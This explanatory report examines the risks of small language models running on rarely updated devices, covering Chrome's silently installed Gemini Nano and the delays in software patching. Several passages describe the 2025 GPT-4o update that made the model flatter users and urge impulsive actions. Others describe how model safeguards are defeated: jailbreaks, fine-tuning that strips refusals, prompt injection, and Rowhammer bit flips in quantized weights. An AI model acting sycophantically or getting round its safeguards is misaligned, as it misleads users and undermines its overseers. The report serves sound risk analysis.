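# Risks from Very Large Numbers of Small AI Models on Devices That Are Rarely Updated

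## What changes when a model runs on the device instead of a server

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own phone, laptop or other device. The most capable current models, called frontier models, normally run in data centres under their developers' control, and people reach them over the internet. Smaller models can run without a data centre. Google's Chrome browser ships with a small language model called Gemini Nano, and Apple runs language models on its devices under the name Apple Intelligence. *As We May Search* (2026) gives both as examples of small models moving from research into products. Anyone with a reasonably recent laptop can also download a model and run it there.

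Running small models on devices creates a safety problem because flaws are harder to fix there. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its servers can replace the model once, and every user gets the replacement. A small model on devices may have a very large number of separate copies, and because makers and owners seldom update those devices, some copies will never receive a fix. How much that matters depends partly on what the models can do and who can still access them.

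### Weights, inference and quantization

A language model consists mostly of one large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which hold what the model learned from example text during training. Engineers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. Reddi's *Generative AI at the Edge* puts models of under about 1 billion parameters at roughly 100 megabytes to 2 gigabytes, small enough for a phone, and models of 1 to 10 billion at 2 to 20 gigabytes, which suits a high-end mobile device or a computer with one graphics processor. Models above 100 billion parameters take up more than 200 gigabytes and stay in the data centre.

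Inference means running a trained model. The software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a long series of multiplications with the weights. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights or require contact with the developer, so anyone who has the model file and a machine with enough memory can keep running the model indefinitely.

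Quantization shrinks the model file by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, a common choice, reduces a model with 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) gives the usual rule, which is to divide each weight by a scaling factor *S*, round, add an offset *Z*, and clip the result to the range that the bits allow.

*X*_q = clip(round(*X* / *S*) + *Z*, *q*_min, *q*_max)

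Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, say from −8 to 7. With a scaling factor of 0.1 and no offset, a weight of 0.34 is stored as 3, which the software reads as 0.3. This rounding introduces a small error in nearly every weight, but Reddi reports that recent 8-bit and 4-bit methods reduce quality only slightly.

Developers also choose how much access to give to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, followed by models available only through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copy and alter, are further along the scale. "Open-weight" and "on-device" do not mean the same thing. Many open-weight models are too large for a laptop, and an app maker can put a model on a phone without publishing its weights. However, *TZ-LLM* (2025),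 citing an earlier study, reports that most mobile apps leave their on-device models completely unprotected, and that the others encrypt only the file, so an attacker can still extract the weights from the phone's memory.

### A harmful request on a provider's server

Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that steals saved passwords from other people's computers. If the model runs on a provider's server, the request goes there, and the model may refuse it. Developers train refusal into the weights, but it works imperfectly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests with jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides training the model, the provider can act at six points.

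1. It can check the account before any request arrives. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk, and it planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions at first only to a small group of testers.
2. It can limit the rate of use. Anthropic's usage policy, in the version recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such terms, lets the company throttle or limit access as well as end it.
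3. It can run filters, separate programs that read requests and answers and can block either.
4. It can keep logs and search them. This brings in patterns that no single message would reveal, such as a month of questions about the same target.
5. It can correct the model, or the filters around it, for everyone at once.
6. It can withdraw the model.

Logs matter most because people can act on them. Under the procedure for threats of violence in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff read it in context. The company can then ban the user, close that person's other accounts and notify the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000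 bans. That total covers breaches of every kind, including use from regions that Anthropic does not serve, so it is a poor measure of how many people asked for something dangerous, but it shows how routinely a provider can cut someone off. Investigators can also use what they learn to improve the defences, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists better classifiers and product safeguards among the results of its misuse cases.

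When a model runs on a server, a correction can reach all users within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of every conversation), and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. Users did not have to install anything for either change. The full rollback took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

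Withdrawal can be even faster. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new model Claude Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers, as Sekulich reported for the BBC in *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

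### Why people want local models

Customers who had built their work on Fable 5 suddenly lost access to it through no action of their own. A local copy is attractive partly because it does not depend on others' decisions. It also protects privacy, since a request that stays on the device exposes nothing to a third party. *HARISSA* (2026) gives the example of clinical records, whose transfer outside the EU is restricted by European data-protection law. A local model also works offline and avoids network delay, which Reddi considers essential for uses such as augmented-reality glasses and robots. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) adds that local models are less exposed to attacks over the network.

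Running a model on the device also lowers the cost of each query. *HARISSA* puts the price of a frontier model at $50 per million tokens of output. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small language model into a mobile word game, puts the cost of each query after the initial download at zero, which is right apart from the electricity. However, small models tend to fail on questions that need specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

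### The same request on a local copy

When a would-be password thief runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the requests never leave the machine. There is no account to check, except perhaps the one used to download the model, and only the laptop's speed limits how many requests the thief can make.

The refusal behavior that the developer trained into the weights remains and may stop a casual user. A determined user can remove it by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of new examples. Some developers have tried to make safeguards resist this, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes the available methods as easy to undo in minutes with a few dozen examples. They may not need to fine-tune the model themselves, because *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien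 and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

Filters give weaker protection because they are separate from the weights and the owner can choose not to run them. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in shipping them with a model, to protect against accidents and unskilled misusers. The developer also can no longer see any logs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers cannot observe use from a central point after a model is downloaded and must rely on indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable models that they host themselves.

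Developers can still correct or withdraw a model that runs on devices, but less effectively. They can publish a better version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone adopts it. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback with its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI has no means of reversing that release. The model is too large for most personal devices, but the same limit applies to small models. Removing the file from public sites slows its spread but leaves existing copies running.

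When a company withdraws an open-weight model from its own service, people may still be able to run it on their devices. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented news stories about her, and Google removed the model from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, as VentureBeat reported. Developers could still download Gemma and run it locally, according to Ars Technica's *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*. Google did not try to recall the copies people already had, and it had no way to do so.

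A vendor keeps more of the six points when it ships the model inside its own browser, app or operating system. Users then reach the model through the vendor's software, which can filter requests, limit their number and download a corrected model. The software could also send logs back to the vendor, but that would reduce the privacy that made the local model attractive. All of this assumes that nobody has copied the weights out and that the device is online. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* warns that disconnected installations cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud.

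### Degrees of patchability

A patch is a change that removes a flaw from software or from a model already in use. A copy is unpatchable if no fix will reach it in practice, whether the obstacle is technical, commercial or legal. Copies can be more or less patchable, depending largely on who maintains the device.

On a managed device, the vendor pushes updates. For example, Google updates Chrome on a laptop without waiting for the user to ask, and can deliver a new version of Gemini Nano in a similar way. Some copies will lag, but Google can update most of them.

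On an unmanaged device, the owner has to install any fix to the model. If someone has downloaded an open-weight model to a home computer, the developer may have published a corrected version long ago, but the old file still works as before, and the owner may never hear about the new one.

Nobody makes updates for an abandoned device. If a security camera's manufacturer goes out of business, for example, the camera keeps recording and its built-in model keeps recognising people, but the owner can't get new fixes for the model and may have no remedy except replacing the camera.

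A device can be up to date while the model on it is not. A phone may receive every system update on the day of release and still hold an open-weight model that its owner installed two years earlier, because those updates fix the operating system and don't change the model's weights. Even when a machine is well managed, its vendor cannot update it remotely while it is offline.

### Misuse, takeover and shared failure

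Discussions of local models easily run together three threats that call for different remedies.

One is misuse by the owner, which harms other people. Examples are the password thief above and people who make sexual images of children with altered open-weight image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, these generators have become the most common tools for that crime. Better updates do little to prevent such misuse, because an owner who wants the dangerous behaviour will decline the patch or keep a copy of the old file.

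In a takeover, the owner is the victim of an outsider who gains control of the device or steers the model on it. Microsoft names three such attacks: prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model will read), tampering with the model, and malicious updates to the firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. When the model runs locally, these attacks happen on the same device that holds the user's data and passwords, and sometimes the controls of physical equipment. Quantization, which stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits, can make tampering easier. Huang and colleagues describe Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs neighbouring memory cells until a stored bit flips. Flipping one bit in the fractional part of a 32-bit weight hardly changes its value, but flipping one bit in a 4-bit weight can change the value by half or reverse its sign. A flip in the right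 place could disable a safeguard. An attacker may also want only the device's internet connection. In all these cases, the owner and the vendor both have reason to want a patch, if they know they need one.

In a shared failure, no attacker is involved, and many copies of a model go wrong in the same way because they are identical. The GPT-4o episode was one, although it happened on servers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The company's tests before launch had generally looked good. If OpenAI had sent the same weights to phones, each phone would have kept the flattering model until somebody replaced it. Companies that build an open-weight model into their own products also inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues note, so one failure can appear under many brands. With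 no attacker, there is no account to ban, and an owner who sees one strange answer has little reason to suspect that thousands of other devices are giving it too.

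## How capable models came to run on ordinary devices

A phone can run a language model only if the weights fit in its memory and its processor can read them quickly enough. Developers have been making smaller models with the same ability, while device makers have been adding memory and faster chips. By 2026, models were small enough and computers capable enough for Google to install a language model on people's computers as part of a web browser, without asking them first.

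### Memory and speed

A byte is 8 bits, so the memory that a model's weights need is:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs 4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 8 billion bytes, or 8 GB. At 4 bits each, it needs 2 GB. A phone with 8 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit version but not the 16-bit version, because the operating system and other apps need memory too. These figures cover only the weights, and the model also needs some working memory to keep track of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

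Fitting the model into memory doesn't make it fast. To produce one token, the processor has to use nearly every weight, and there are far too many weights to keep in the small, fast memory on the processor itself. It therefore fetches them all from main memory again for each token. Once a weight arrives, the processor typically does only one multiplication and one addition with it, so it spends most of its time waiting for the next ones. This sets an approximate upper limit on speed:

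tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver each second. A phone with a bandwidth of 60 GB per second, a round figure for a recent high-end phone, can produce at most 60 ÷ 2 = 30 tokens per second with the 2 GB 4-bit model, which is faster than most people read. With the 8 GB 16-bit model, the limit would be 7.5 tokens per second, even if the phone had room for it. Quantization therefore makes the model faster as well as smaller.

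| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Speed limit at 4 bits and 60 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | 60 tokens per second |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | 30 tokens per second |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 4 tokens per second |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 50 GB | 1.2 tokens per second |

Mixture-of-experts models get around part of this limit by using only some of their weights for each token. A model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token still takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, but the processor reads only about 1.5 GB per token. With a memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second, it can generate at most 40 tokens per second, compared with 4 if the processor had to read all the weights. This design suits laptops that have plenty of memory but modest bandwidth.

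### How fast capable models are shrinking

The formulas give the size of model a device can run, but its usefulness depends on how much ability developers can fit into it. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measured how this has changed. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, downloaded results for more than 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each model's score was its average on six tests of skills such as following instructions, mathematics, reasoning and expert knowledge.

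The leaderboard didn't record when developers had created each model, so Puri used the date when a particular configuration file first appeared in the model's online folder. For each date, Puri collected all the models that had passed a given score and found the 25th-percentile size, below which a quarter of those models fell. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell substantially for the other four scores Puri tracked, between 30% and 50%. Puri consulted web sources in May 2025, so the year was probably from 2024 to 2025.

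A tenfold fall in a year means that the size needed halves about every three and a half months. There are several reasons to treat that number with caution. The paper gives it only for the 35% score, although the abstract's wording, "more than 10X", is more general. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on these tests without making them more useful, and that some models may have improved after the date assigned to them. The 25th percentile also depends on what people upload. If they add hundreds of variants of one good small model, the percentile falls even though the smallest model able to reach 35% has not changed.

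Puri found that Meta's Llama models improved over time at every size, and that scores for the different sizes moved towards about 45%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost roughly one fifteenth as much per token of output as GPT-4 had in early 2023, and did about as well or better on many tests. Price is weaker evidence of a model's size, though, because it also depends on hardware and profit margins. Tests on people avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. Puri cites a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political questions than a human control group.

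None of this directly measures how long an ability takes to get from a frontier model to a phone. The leaderboard covers only open models, and the best of them scored 52%. Puri's rate allows a rough calculation. If the size needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, a 30-billion-parameter model would match today's 100-billion-parameter model after about six months, and a 4-billion-parameter model would do so after about 17 months. To match today's trillion-parameter model, they would take about 18 and 29 months, respectively.

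Calculating those delays requires assuming that a trend found at one fairly low score also holds for much harder tasks, which nobody has shown, and that it has continued since 2025. Frontier developers also rarely publish the sizes of their models, so the starting point is a guess. A delay of between half a year and two and a half years is plausible, but the true figure could be outside that range and probably differs between abilities. Factual knowledge, for example, may be harder to fit into a small file than a writing style.

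Hardware is also improving. Puri found that processing power and memory bandwidth are rising in both Nvidia's data-centre chips and Apple's MacBooks. The United States restricts exports of many of the most powerful data-centre chips, but anyone can buy a MacBook. Puri treats models with fewer than 30 billion parameters as increasingly able to run on cheap hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model needs up to 15 GB of memory, which suits a well-equipped laptop better than a phone.

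### What ships in phones, computers, cars and robots

Like Apple's devices, some Android phones have a language model built into the operating system. As of April 2026, Google's developers were working on a way for websites in Chrome for Android to use that model, according to *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), a request to launch a new Chrome feature. On desktop computers, Chrome downloads its own model. Microsoft's Edge browser gives websites the same kind of access to a different model, and Microsoft has tested its small model Phi for this purpose. People can also install open-weight models themselves with programs such as Ollama.

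Cars, cameras and robots use a wider range of models, many of which don't handle language at all. Puri estimated the computing that a self-driving car needs to recognise objects by assuming eight cameras, each taking one picture per second, and a detection program that performs about 80 billion operations on each picture. Such a program can fail to detect a pedestrian, but it can't write malware. A count that includes both these programs and chatbots would therefore be of little use for judging the risk of misuse, although both kinds of model can have flaws that are hard to fix.

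Small language models used in machines can be tiny. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks*, Satish Ganesan of the chip company Synaptics gives the example of a robotic arm whose model might have 70 million parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, that would take up only 70 megabytes. Ganesan also points out that many sensing devices don't need a language model. The article's other examples of edge devices range from cars with driver-assistance systems to smart doorbells. Carmakers have spent heavily on securing safety-critical systems, but security is much less consistent for small language models in cheaper connected devices.

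A device with an AI feature may not run a model itself. A talking toy, for example, may contain only a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection to a model on a server, although the toy's firmware may still be insecure.

### How Chrome installed a 4 GB model

Google has offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. The browser uses it for tasks such as detecting scams and helping people write. The model became widely known in May 2026 because of *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post on That Privacy Guy, the blog of computer scientist and privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff.

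Hanff had set up a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for an automated check of 100 websites. The software left each page open for five minutes, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. Six days later Hanff noticed that the profile contained about 4 GB of model weights. The Mac's record of file changes showed that Chrome had created a folder for the model on the afternoon of 24 April and had moved the finished file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's settings for the profile showed that it had also measured the computer's graphics memory and test-run the model once.

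The installed version was numbered 2025.8.8.1141. The first part appears to be a date, which would make the model more than eight months old when it arrived.

Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed much of this. The reporter found the file on one Mac and agreed that Chrome never asks before installing it. The reporter deleted the folder, but the file came back within minutes. A second Mac and a colleague's laptop did not have it, but it appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after an update to Chrome 148.

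Google told Engadget that the model provides security features and developer tools without sending users' data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when a device runs low on resources. In February 2026, Google had begun adding a switch to Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads. Engadget noted that Hanff, who had described more awkward ways to remove the model, seemed to have missed the switch. Google's statement did not dispute that Chrome installs the model without asking. In Hanff's own legal opinion, this breaks European law, which generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device.

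According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, updated November 2026), the download normally begins when a website or other software first tries to create a session with a browser feature that relies on Gemini Nano. Chrome then runs a quick test of the graphics processor and chooses either a larger version of the model, with about 4 billion parameters, or a smaller one, with about 2 billion. Some computers without a suitable graphics processor can run the model on their main processor instead. The download continues in the background if the user closes the tab that started it, and if the user closes the browser, it can resume when they reopen it within 30 days.

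That account doesn't obviously fit Hanff's test, because websites can create a session only after the user has interacted with the page, and Hanff's profile had no user. However, Google says that soon after someone starts using a new profile, a website can sometimes trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available, if Chrome's scam detection is active. One of the 100 websites may have done this. Hanff instead points to a setting in the profile called "OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload", which suggests that Google had a separate system for installing the model in the background. Either way, the model can arrive before the device's owner has tried to use it.

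The file's size also hints at how Google stores the model. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, a study by the security company TrendAI, puts it at 4.27 GB. If the file holds 4 billion parameters and little else, the memory formula gives about 8.5 bits per parameter, so Google would be using less aggressive quantization than the common 4 bits. Alternatively, the file may contain more parameters than the rounded figure suggests.

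### Which websites can use the model

Web pages use Gemini Nano through the Prompt API, a set of commands that lets a page send text, images or sound to the browser's model and receive text back. Google opened the API to browser extensions in June 2025 and began a trial with websites that August. On 1 April 2026 Bogadi asked other Chrome developers to approve its release to all websites in Chrome 148, and three had approved it by 8 April.

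According to TrendAI, any website that uses an encrypted HTTPS connection, as most now do, can run the model on a visitor's computer. Chrome doesn't require the visitor's permission, show that the model is running or limit how often a site uses it. A site could therefore use its visitors' processors and electricity for its own work, and the visitors might notice only that their computers had slowed down.

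MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, explains that a web page can create a session with the model only if the user has recently interacted with the page, for example by clicking. This prevents a page from starting the model as soon as it loads, but people click on most pages they visit, usually without thinking of the click as permission for anything. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), advertisements and other content embedded from a different website cannot use the model unless the page explicitly allows it.

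Other browser makers disagree about whether websites should have this access. MDN lists two that oppose the Prompt API, and Bogadi recorded a negative response from the developers of Firefox's browser engine before the launch. In October, *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop* (Vargas, 2026) described Opera's more cautious design, a preview called WebAI. The preview also lets websites use local models, but users control access separately for each site.

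Microsoft's Edge developers had helped design the API, yet one of the strongest late objections drew on their experience. On 30 April, Alex Russell proposed switching the feature off in Chrome 148 and returning it to testing. Russell was concerned, among other things, that websites cannot request a particular version of the model, so an update could break a site that relies on the old version's behavior. Rick Byers, who had approved the launch, replied that Chrome 148 had already gone to some users and would reach everyone within days. Byers added that Google normally reserves such late shutdowns for emergencies in which users face significant harm.

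Reilly Grant, another Chrome developer, defended the lack of choice over versions, arguing that the browser should pick one model for all sites to share because people would need far more bandwidth, disk space and memory if every website downloaded its own. However, a flaw in the shared model affects every website that uses it. A site's developer also can't write code that checks which version a visitor has. Users can look up the version on one of Chrome's internal pages, but few are likely to know that the page exists.

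### How many copies there are

Hanff wrote that Chrome's behaviour affects hundreds of millions of devices, but acknowledged that Google does not publish a count. Hanff estimated the climate impact of the downloads for 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion devices, equal to about 3%, 15% and 30% of Chrome's users. These numbers are illustrative and don't show how many devices have the model. Chrome has between 3.45 and 3.83 billion users by the estimates Hanff cites, but that includes people who use it only on a phone, where Chrome doesn't install the model. One billion copies would therefore require much more than 30% of desktop users to have the model.

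Many desktop computers don't qualify either. According to Google's Prompt API guide, last updated in September 2025, a computer needed either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of its own memory, or both 16 GB of main memory and a processor with at least four cores. It also needed 22 GB of free disk space and an internet connection without a data limit. By August 2026, Google put the free space needed at about 20 GB (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*), although the model itself still took up only about 4 GB.

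A computer that meets these requirements may still not have the model. Half of the staff at the fact-checking site Snopes who checked their own computers found it. Together with Engadget's three computers, this is far too small and unusual a sample to estimate the worldwide share, but it shows that a computer with Chrome can't be assumed to have the model. The number of copies can also fall, because Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs low and can delete it when a user has not met Chrome's conditions for 30 days. Those conditions may include using the model.

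Even an installed copy may get little use. Chrome's most visible AI feature, the "AI Mode" button in the address bar, sends questions to Google's servers, and Hanff found that the features using the local model were mostly in menus that few people open. A copy its owner never uses still matters for security because websites can call it.

So "billions" is a projection, not a measured count of the language models now running on people's devices. The projection is reasonable if phone makers keep building models into their operating systems and if websites in Chrome for Android gain access to them. The number of devices with any kind of AI model, including those that only recognise faces or filter noise, is certainly larger, but most of those models could not follow a written instruction.

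## Why software updates fail to reach devices

The software on a phone, router, camera or laptop comes from several companies, and a fix usually has to pass through most of them before it reaches the owner. Any of these companies can delay or withhold the fix, and they often gain little from passing it on because the customer has already paid for the device.

| Step | Who acts | Who usually bears the cost |
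|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Researchers, the vendor's testers or attackers | The vendor, or volunteers in open-source projects |
| Writing the fix | Developers of the faulty component | Their employer, or the volunteers themselves |
| Adapting it to the chip | Chip maker | Chip maker |
| Building and testing it for the device | Device maker | Device maker, with no new sale to pay for it |
| Passing it through the network | Mobile carrier or internet provider, for some devices | The operator |
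| Signing it | Device maker or operating-system vendor | The same company |
| Delivering it | Device maker, operating-system vendor or app store | The vendor for servers, the owner for data |
| Installing it | The device's software, the owner or an administrator | The owner, in time and storage |
| Restarting | The owner or an administrator | The owner, in interrupted use |

### Finding the flaw and writing the fix

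When someone reports a flaw, developers must first check that it is real. AI has made reports much easier to write, but people still do most of the checking. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog of reports that led the cURL data-transfer project and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws in open-source software, to close their programmes. Attackers also increasingly exploit flaws before a patch exists.

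Writing the fix can be quick. In a sample of flaws in popular open-source applications, *Talos* (2017) found that developers fixed 43% within a week of disclosure but took more than 30 days to fix a third. Those figures predate AI coding tools, which may have shortened this step. The later steps depend more on companies' schedules and priorities.

### How a fix reaches an Android phone

Android's core, or kernel, is a version of Linux. After Linux developers publish a fix, Google merges it into Android's kernel and releases versions labeled by date. Device makers build their firmware from one of these versions and add drivers for their own hardware.

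*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) measured how long fixes took to arrive for 17 Linux flaws that AI agents had exploited on Android. The fixes that reached Google's release versions took a median of 21.5 days, and those that reached the firmware of Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones took a median of 181 days. The 181-day figure is based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Another nine were still unpatched when the study ended, so the typical delay is probably longer.

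A published fix also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. AI agents using publicly available models needed a median of 14.3 hours and $321 to produce each working attack.

A phone can receive regular updates and still miss a fix it needs. Google had a kernel release that fixed one flaw ready on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still using an older version on 15 September. In those 76 days, Google issued three firmware releases for the phone, two of which updated its kernel without fixing the flaw.

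Part of the problem may be that nobody had marked these fixes as urgent. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Google's monthly Android security bulletins. Once a fix was available for a phone's kernel, it took a median of 96 days to reach the phone if the flaw had been widely publicised, and 161 days if it had not. Publicity may have sped up the fixes, but with three cases in one group and five in the other, the difference could have other causes.

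Google makes both Android and the Pixel, but it has to pass Android patches to other manufacturers before their phones can be updated. Arntz (2026) explains in *Google issues Android security updates* that these manufacturers test the patches and sometimes modify them. Samsung updates some models, including the Galaxy S22 series, every three months instead of every month.

Updates can be delayed even after a chip maker has released a fix. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) found that Qualcomm, which makes chips for many Android phones, had released its own fixes before Google's Android team did. Device makers then have to pass the fixes on, and *An Empirical Study of Android Security Bulletins in Different Vendors* (2020) found that Samsung, LG and Huawei differed in how they handled flaws in Qualcomm's components. Delays were unlikely for flaws with fixes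 in Android's public code.

Mobile carriers have also delayed updates. Fortune's *Android Lollipop now most popular* (2016) reported that carriers often took a long time to send new Android versions to customers' phones. Google can now avoid some of these delays by updating parts of the system through its app store. According to Google's March bulletin (2026), devices with Android 10 or later may receive such updates.

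### Routers, cameras and old components

Makers of routers and cameras often build their firmware from other people's software components and leave those components unchanged for years. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) compared the components in firmware with the newest versions available when the firmware came out. The components were on average 1,948 days behind, or more than five years, and those in routers were further behind than those in cameras. An owner who installed the latest firmware on the day of its release could therefore still be running code that was years out of date. *AutoFirm* (2024) found that manufacturers took about 1.34 years on average to update a vulnerable library.

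Some products never receive a patch. *Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (2022) identified 423 device models that their vendor had never patched and 370 that had received 2 to 19 patches. These are counts of device models, so they don't show what share of the devices in people's homes were never patched.

Many internet providers could install router updates for their customers because they already manage the routers remotely through a protocol called TR-069. *Watching the Weak Link into Your Home* (2020) monitored this traffic in ten households in Western Europe, covering five providers and nine router models. Manufacturers released updates for three of the models during the study, but the researchers never saw a provider install one. Two owners installed updates themselves, after 4 and 20 days, while a third router had gone ten months without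 its update. The households were too few, and recruited through personal contacts, so the study can't show how providers behave in general, but it is evidence that a remote update system can go unused.

Regulation can also block updates. In October 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) changed its rules on modifying equipment that it lists as a security risk. On 23 March 2026 it added foreign-made consumer routers to the list, which would have barred manufacturers from sending security updates to routers already in people's homes. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) waived this restriction the same day, until at least March 2027. In May the agency extended the waiver to at least January 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026).

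### Signing, installing and restarting

Before sending an update, the vendor signs it with a secret key. The device checks the signature and rejects any update without a valid one. This keeps out malicious updates, but it also means that only someone with the key can update the device. If a camera maker closes and its key is lost, volunteers may be able to write a fix, but the camera will not install it.

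To receive an update, a device has to be switched on, connected and able to store it. If installation isn't automatic, the owner has to notice the update and agree to it. Many fixes take effect only after a restart, because the old program stays in memory until then. Restarting a machine in a factory or hospital may mean stopping work.

Updates can also do damage, which gives administrators a good reason to test them before installing them. During testing, devices remain exposed to the flaws the updates are meant to fix. In August 2017 LockState, an American maker of smart locks, sent about 500 of its locks firmware meant for a different model. The locks lost their connection to the company's servers, so LockState could not repair them with another update, and owners had to send part of the lock back or wait for a replacement. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows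 computers.

### Devices past the end of support

Google stopped issuing security patches for Android 13 in March 2026, about three and a half years after releasing it (heise online, *Android 13*, 2026). By August, about 56.7% of Android devices ran version 14 or later, according to StatCounter figures cited in Dexter's *Более миллиарда Android-устройств остались без обновлений безопасности* ("More than a billion Android devices left without security updates", 2026). The other 43% or so ran versions that Google no longer patches. That would be about 1.3 billion devices, based on Google's count of more than 3 billion active Android devices. StatCounter measures visits to web pages, so its figures only approximate the share of devices running each version.

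Some of these devices still have a source of fixes. Bayton's *Android versions*, a reference page on Android support, notes that manufacturers may continue to issue updates after Google stops. Google can still update some networking, media and cryptographic components through its app store, but Dexter points out that those updates don't fix flaws in the kernel, drivers or manufacturer's firmware.

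Many of these older phones lack the memory to run a useful language model, so the 1.3 billion figure overstates the number of unpatchable language models. It is more useful as a guide to what will happen to phones now sold with built-in models. Manufacturers will eventually stop supporting those phones too, and many owners will probably keep using them.

Attackers seek out unsupported equipment. A US and British government fact sheet published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, warns that state-backed attackers use old firewalls, routers and similar devices to enter networks and stay there. The US government has ordered its civilian agencies to list such equipment within three months and replace anything already out of support within a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Most households keep no list of their old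 devices.

### Estimating how many devices stay unpatched

A simple formula gives the share of devices still unpatched *t* days after a fix becomes available to them:

U(t) = a + (1 − a) × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a vendor releases a fix for one billion devices. A share *a* of them will never get it, and the rest install it with a half-life of *h*, the number of days it takes for half of the remaining patchable devices to do so. If *a* = 0.1 and *h* = 30 days, one eighth of the 900 million patchable devices are still unpatched after 90 days, or three half-lives. Adding the 100 million that will never get the fix gives about 212 million exposed devices. After a year, almost all the patchable devices have the fix, and about 100 million devices remain exposed.

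These inputs are illustrative. Changing them shows how speed and coverage affect the result:

| Never patched (*a*) | Half-life (*h*) | Unpatched after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 days | 550 million | 212 million | 100 million |
| 10% | 15 days | 325 million | 114 million | 100 million |
| 5% | 30 days | 525 million | 169 million | 50 million |

Halving the half-life helps a lot in the first three months but makes almost no difference after a year. To reduce the number of devices left unpatched in the long term, vendors have to reach those that would otherwise never get the fix. In the first example, devices that eventually install the patch account for about 39 billion device-days of exposure in total, nearly all of it in the first year. Devices that never install it add 36.5 billion every year until they go out of use.

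*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes patching data that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Qualys tracked flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and counted each flaw on each machine as a separate case. In 2025, 35% of cases were still unfixed 28 days after the flaw was listed, up from 27% in 2024, and 9%, or about 47 million cases, remained unfixed in the long term.

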